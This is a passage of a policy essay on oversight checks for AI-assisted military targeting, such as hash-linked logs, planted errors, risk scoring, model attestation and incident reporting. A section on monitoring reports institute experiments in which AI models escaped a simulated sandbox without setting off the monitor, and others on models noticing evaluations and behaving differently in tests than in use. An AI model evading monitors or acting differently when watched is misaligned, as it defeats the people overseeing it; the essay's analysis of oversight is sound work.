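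This is a good argument against asking a judge to approve each strike, but the surveillance court didn't approve each of the FBI's searches. It set conditions for the whole program and reviewed the results. That kind of oversight need not delay an urgent decision. A commander's speed helps only after somebody has found the fault. Military investigations usually begin with a known incident, such as a bombed school, while the Justice Department's lawyers found the FBI's filter during a routine visit to a field office.

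## Which checks could work without exposing secrets?

An outsider can learn much about how carefully people check targets without learning what the targets are. Congress could require any of the eight checks below, several of which have long been used in civilian fields. The Pentagon already has limited forms of two, since it tests models before deployment and Claude Gov scores prompts for risk. There seems to be no public evidence that it uses the others on targeting software.

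| Check | Who would have to agree | Where it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident logs | The Pentagon and the integrator | Website security certificates |
| Planted errors | The commander whose staff take the test | Airport baggage screening |
| Risk scores read by auditors | The Pentagon and the maker of the scoring software | Claude Gov records scores, but it is unclear who reads them |
| Developer staff on site | The Pentagon and the developer | OpenAI has promised cleared staff but published few details |
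| Counts and summaries | The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies | FBI search statistics; Anthropic's study of commercial Claude |
| Proof of which model ran | The Pentagon, the cloud provider and the chip maker | Commercial cloud services |
| Tests on realistic targeting tasks | The Pentagon's test and program offices | Pentagon tests of each Claude version |
| Protected incident reports | The Pentagon, and perhaps Congress | Civil aviation |

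### A log that nobody can quietly edit

After a wrong strike, an investigator needs to know what the software recommended, which model version was running, what the reviewer opened and for how long, and what they decided. An ordinary log can record all of this, but an administrator could later delete an embarrassing entry. Linking each entry to the previous one with a hash makes such a deletion detectable.

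A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. In a linked log, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling and recording the actions of AI agents, uses essentially this formula:

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ)*

Here *rᵢ* is the new record, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint, ∥ means joining the two together, and *H* is the hash function.

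A simplified example with three-digit fingerprints shows the effect. Each fingerprint is the last three digits of 7 times the sum of three numbers: the previous fingerprint (0 at the start), the folder's number, and the seconds the reviewer had the folder open.

| Folder | Seconds open | Original fingerprint | Recalculated without folder 202 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 340 | 787 | 787 |
| 202 | 30 | 133 | (deleted) |
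| 203 | 415 | 257 | 835 |
| 204 | 95 | 892 | 938 |

Suppose folder 202 led to a wrong strike, and someone deletes its entry to hide the 30-second review. The log still lists 257 as the fingerprint for folder 203, but recalculating it from the remaining entries now gives 835. The forger could hide this mismatch by recalculating every later fingerprint, so that the log ends in 938. An inspector general who had written down the original final fingerprint, 892, that evening would still know that someone had changed the log.

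The forger could easily cheat this toy version by also changing folder 204's time from 95 seconds to 517, which would make the log end in 892 again. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a real hash function such as SHA-256.

The inspector needs only the final fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the targets, so a congressional committee could keep a copy outside the classified network. The software would add random characters to each record before computing its fingerprint, so that nobody could guess a short record and test the guess. The outside copy is essential because the links alone don't show whether someone has deleted entries from the end of the log. The linked log in *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, still passes its own check after someone has deleted the latest entries, or all of them.

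An auditor can also verify the log without reading all of it. *Mandato* replaces sensitive values with fingerprints that an auditor can compare with the originals later. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the entries and lets the operator disclose them one at a time. Limiting access matters because a complete record of American targeting would be valuable to a foreign spy, and Ditz and colleagues list bribery and disgruntled employees among the threats to human oversight.

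Tamper-evident logging is a mature technology. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that it is older than current AI systems. *Right to History* (2026) reports that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that exposes fraudulent website certificates, now covers billions of certificates. It also cites research in which a log of 80 million events needed only three kilobytes of proof.

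Reviewers would have reasons to both welcome and fear such a log. *AUDITA* (2026) describes earlier work on signed, witnessed logs, which tie a fault to whoever caused it and let those who acted correctly refute false accusations. Such a record could protect the officer in the warehouse case, whose screen didn't show the age of the database entry. But *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) warns that signatures can expose people to coercion, and suggests letting them sign under pseudonyms. A commander could also use the recorded times to hurry the slowest reviewers, who may be the most careful.

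A log protects only the events recorded in it. *Agent Flight Recorder* doesn't guarantee that every event will be recorded, and the FBI's filter went unrecorded for a decade. Even a complete log shows what people did but can't establish what a building was. For the school at Minab, it could show who dismissed an alert or whether anyone opened a recent image. But if several officers had each spent an hour on the outdated entry, the log would make their review look thorough.

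### What airports have learned from fake threats

Airports measure how many threats baggage screeners catch by planting fake ones. Software called threat image projection inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described U.S. systems that would keep each screener's responses for the aviation regulator. Britain's regulated aviation security program also includes the method, according to the contractor QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

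*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest published test of the method. They analyzed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The software planted a threat in 2.9 percent of bags. When a screener reported a threat, the system immediately showed whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examined the bag again without the planted image.

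Buser and colleagues compared these scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had almost 50 percent better odds of passing a covert test. Screeners caught 79 percent of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. Some planted images look artificial, so a screener who catches 90 percent of them will probably catch a smaller share of real threats.

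A useful score also requires many planted cases. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 per screener before 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than chance. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend a stricter standard, which required 214 cases on average. The number of cases needed rose over the four years as the screeners' scores improved and bunched together near the top. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images.

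Planted cases can also show when people tire. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research center for security screening, cites a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted images after ten minutes. A targeting cell could use the same kind of data to set the length of shifts.

Targeting would need stronger safeguards than baggage screening, because a fake target must never reach a pilot. The software would have to reveal the planted error as soon as the reviewer decided. The safest course would be to plant errors in folders for planned targets that still need several approvals, and never in targets that turn up during an operation. A commander who found even that too dangerous could test staff on old cases in an exercise, but people may look harder than usual when they know they are being tested.

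### 200 planted errors among 10,000 recommendations

Suppose a command plants 200 errors among 10,000 recommendations, which is 2 percent and close to the airport's rate. Its reviewers catch 130 of them, or 65 percent. Chance affects that figure, and the usual formula for a 95 percent interval shows by how much:

*0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 200) = 0.65 ± 0.066*

The interval runs from 58 to 72 percent. If the command repeated the test many times, about 95 percent of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true catch rate.

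The commander can conclude that the reviewers miss between 28 and 42 percent of errors like the planted ones. An official who had told Congress that human review catches nearly every mistake would have to withdraw that claim for errors of this kind.

The result also allows a rough estimate of how many genuine errors got through. Suppose the reviewers found 65 genuine errors among the other 9,800 recommendations. If genuine errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, those 65 are about 65 percent of the total, so there were about 100 genuine errors and about 35 were missed. The ends of the interval give a range of 26 to 46 missed errors, before allowing for chance variation in the count of 65. The airport results suggest that planted errors are often easier to spot, so the number missed is probably higher.

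An average catch rate can hide which kinds of error reviewers miss. Suppose 150 of the planted errors were visible in the folder, such as mistyped coordinates, and reviewers caught 120 of them, or 80 percent. The other 50 were outdated database entries that only a recent image could expose, and reviewers caught 10, or 20 percent. These separate rates are a reason to put a recent image in every folder. A commander who saw only the overall rate of 65 percent might instead give reviewers more time.

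Nobody should use this test to rank individual reviewers. If 20 reviewers shared the 200 planted errors equally, each saw ten, and a reviewer who caught eight may be no better than one who caught five. The count of 130 catches also doesn't measure how many sound targets the reviewers rejected. Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms either, because their data didn't separate them from bags that screeners had stopped for other reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid. The command could measure these rejections by mixing in folders that it had independently confirmed were sound.

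Planting errors makes them more common, which probably keeps reviewers more alert. The 65 percent figure might therefore fall if the command stopped planting them.

### Risk scores that an auditor reads

Auditors can't read every prompt and every folder, but software on the classified network could score them to show which to read first. Suppose officers send a model 10,000 prompts a day and it answers 30 of them wrongly. An auditor who reads 100 at random has only a 26 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 30. If the software puts 20 of the 30 among its 100 highest scores, an auditor who reads those 100 finds 20 errors for the same amount of reading. The auditor should still read some low-scoring prompts at random, because the other ten errors would otherwise go unnoticed.

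Scores for targeting would flag a folder that relies on a single source, contains no recent image or contradicts another database, whereas Claude Gov's scores rate how risky a prompt looks. Many of these checks need only simple rules. Senior officials reportedly bypassed such warnings before the Minab strike, so the scores would have to reach someone outside the command quickly enough for the command to correct the folder before a strike.

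This check depends on the Pentagon giving auditors access, and the scoring software can miss things, especially when it monitors AI agents. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute calls many monitoring techniques new and their limits poorly understood. In one of the institute's experiments, AI models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can do. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, but the model still refused to try in 64 percent of runs.

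The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so monitoring remains useful. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's technical report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. Outside reviewers also found gaps in monitoring on a developer's own systems (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

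### Developer staff inside the building

A developer's engineers could get security clearances, work in a government building and read a sample of prompts and answers there. They would recognize faults that a military auditor might take for bad luck. Dario Amodei similarly told the Pentagon in an email that Anthropic's proposed limits on Claude came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Judge Lin's August 2026 ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), quotes the email.

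The engineers would then have to describe the fault to colleagues who have no clearance. They could keep the intercepted call on the classified network and invent an example that triggers the same error. If the model keeps translating a word for cooking oil as "fuel", an engineer could use that word in a harmless sentence about a restaurant. A security officer would check the sentence and release it, and the developer would use it to train and test the next version.

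This would help with recurring faults much more than with a wrong fact about one building. The engineers would still work for a company that wants to keep its customer. But if they had to send every report to an inspector general at the same time, neither the company nor the command could hide a fault on its own.

No public account seems to describe developer staff doing this for targeting, so outsiders can't judge how well it works. The Pentagon would have to admit employees of a company whose questions it might resent, and the company would have to assign some of its best engineers to work they couldn't discuss with most of their colleagues.

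### Counts and summaries without content

The military could publish how many targets its reviewers rejected, how long the typical review lasted, and how often a second source changed the decision.

AI can also summarize what people use a model for. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in millions of conversations with commercial Claude without people having to read them. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, a model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details. The system then groups similar descriptions and discards groups below a certain size, such as 50 conversations. Another model then grades each remaining summary for privacy from 1 to 5.

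A summary of AI use on a classified network might report that 30 percent of requests were for translation and 5 percent were for ranking weapons. But leaving out small groups of conversations could hide the uses that matter most. If a unit broke the rules by having a model choose targets for an autonomous weapon in 40 conversations, a summary that left out groups smaller than 50 would omit them. A cleared auditor would therefore need to see the small groups, even if the public doesn't.

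Totals can also reveal secrets. If one report gives 412 rejected targets for all the combatant commands and another gives 380 for all but one, anybody can work out that the missing command rejected 32. Publishing yearly totals some months late would reduce this risk and the risk of revealing an upcoming attack, but it would also delay the discovery of problems. The yearly counts of FBI searches show that intelligence agencies can tolerate some publication, though such totals omit anything the software didn't record.

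### Proving which model ran

An audit of one model is of little use if the analysts were using another. The simplest precaution is to fingerprint the approved model's file, as with a log entry, and compare the result with a fingerprint of the file on the classified machine. A match shows that the approved file is stored there, but the machine could still be running a different one.

Hardware attestation lets an auditor check what software a machine loaded without seeing any prompts. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the machine's chip. When the machine starts, the chip takes fingerprints of the software it loads. The auditor sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprints with its key. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old answer. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match the approved versions, the auditor knows the machine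 loaded the approved software.

Large cloud companies already sell this service, so the main work would be adapting it to classified data centers. It could settle one part of the dispute over Claude, since the Pentagon could confirm that a supplier hadn't changed a model after delivery. The guarantee is weaker against someone who controls the building. Researchers with physical access to a machine have extracted keys from some chips of this kind.

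Cryptographic proofs can avoid the need to trust the chip. In a zero-knowledge proof, the operator shows mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's internal numbers. But in 2024 researchers needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Methods have probably improved since, but proving every answer would hardly be practical for a targeting cell that handles thousands of requests a day.

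An easier check is for a cleared auditor to rerun the same prompt through the approved model and compare the answers. Language models choose some of their words at random, so the log would need to include the starting number for those choices (the random seed) as well as the model's fingerprint. *AUDITA* proposes recording both. Small differences between chips can still change an answer, so a mismatch would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove tampering.

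All these methods show only that the approved model ran. A model that mislabels food stores would still pass, and so would a system with an unchanged model but a ten-year-old target database.

### Testing officers and software together

When the Pentagon tests new Claude versions, it checks the model's answers. A test of the oversight would give real officers the software and realistic folders, then count how many errors got past them. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding standards for an overseer: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair does better than either alone. To test the third, the Pentagon would have to give comparable folders to officers alone, to the software alone, and to both together.

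The examiners need cases where they know the truth, which is hard to find in war. They could use sites that troops later captured and searched, or buildings in the United States disguised as foreign ones, since someone can go inside and check. Old targeting cases are riskier because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has begun training models on its past reports, and a model trained on the answer to a test case will score better than it would on a new one.

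In the Anthropic case, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would physical equipment, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That is a good argument for testing how officers and models behave together, because nobody can find a model's faults by inspecting it.

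However, models may behave differently when they suspect a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96 percent of runs in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. A good result could therefore mean that the model is reliable, or only that it is careful when it thinks it is being checked.

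Models don't always behave better in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how AI agents at OpenAI responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use. All six models they studied did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its score substantially, upward if the description was correct and downward if it was wrong. Examiners therefore can't correct for a model's suspicion just by subtracting a few points from its score. Planted errors in daily work are a useful cross-check, since a model has less reason to think an ordinary folder is part of a test.

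Even a fair test's results apply only to one version of the software and one pace of work. Officers who catch 80 percent of errors at 20 folders a day may catch far fewer at 100, so the examiners should test at the pace the commander expects in war. The Pentagon's goal of adopting new models within 30 days leaves little time to test each one. A short test of each version and a full test every year might be a workable compromise.

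### Reports that don't end a career

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake, but that airline warned only its own pilots.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and issues warnings. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

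A similar system for targeting could run entirely on a classified network, with reports going to an office that has no influence over promotions. The Pentagon could set it up without a new law, though a later secretary would find it harder to withdraw a promise to protect people who report if that promise were written into law. The armed forces already promise confidentiality to some witnesses in safety investigations of aircraft crashes. The Senate committee's draft would collect records of near misses in a central repository, but officers also need to know that a report won't harm them.

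These reports would record some of the successes that otherwise stay secret. An officer who noticed that a warehouse had become a food store could report the outdated entry, and the receiving office could ask every command to check entries of the same age. But the number of reports can't serve as an error rate, because it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. If the number doubles, officers may be making more mistakes, or they may have started to trust the reporting system.

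Reports need an office that must act on them. The analyst who recorded the change at Minab in 2019 did what a reporting system requires, but nobody was responsible for passing the correction to the people who chose the targets.
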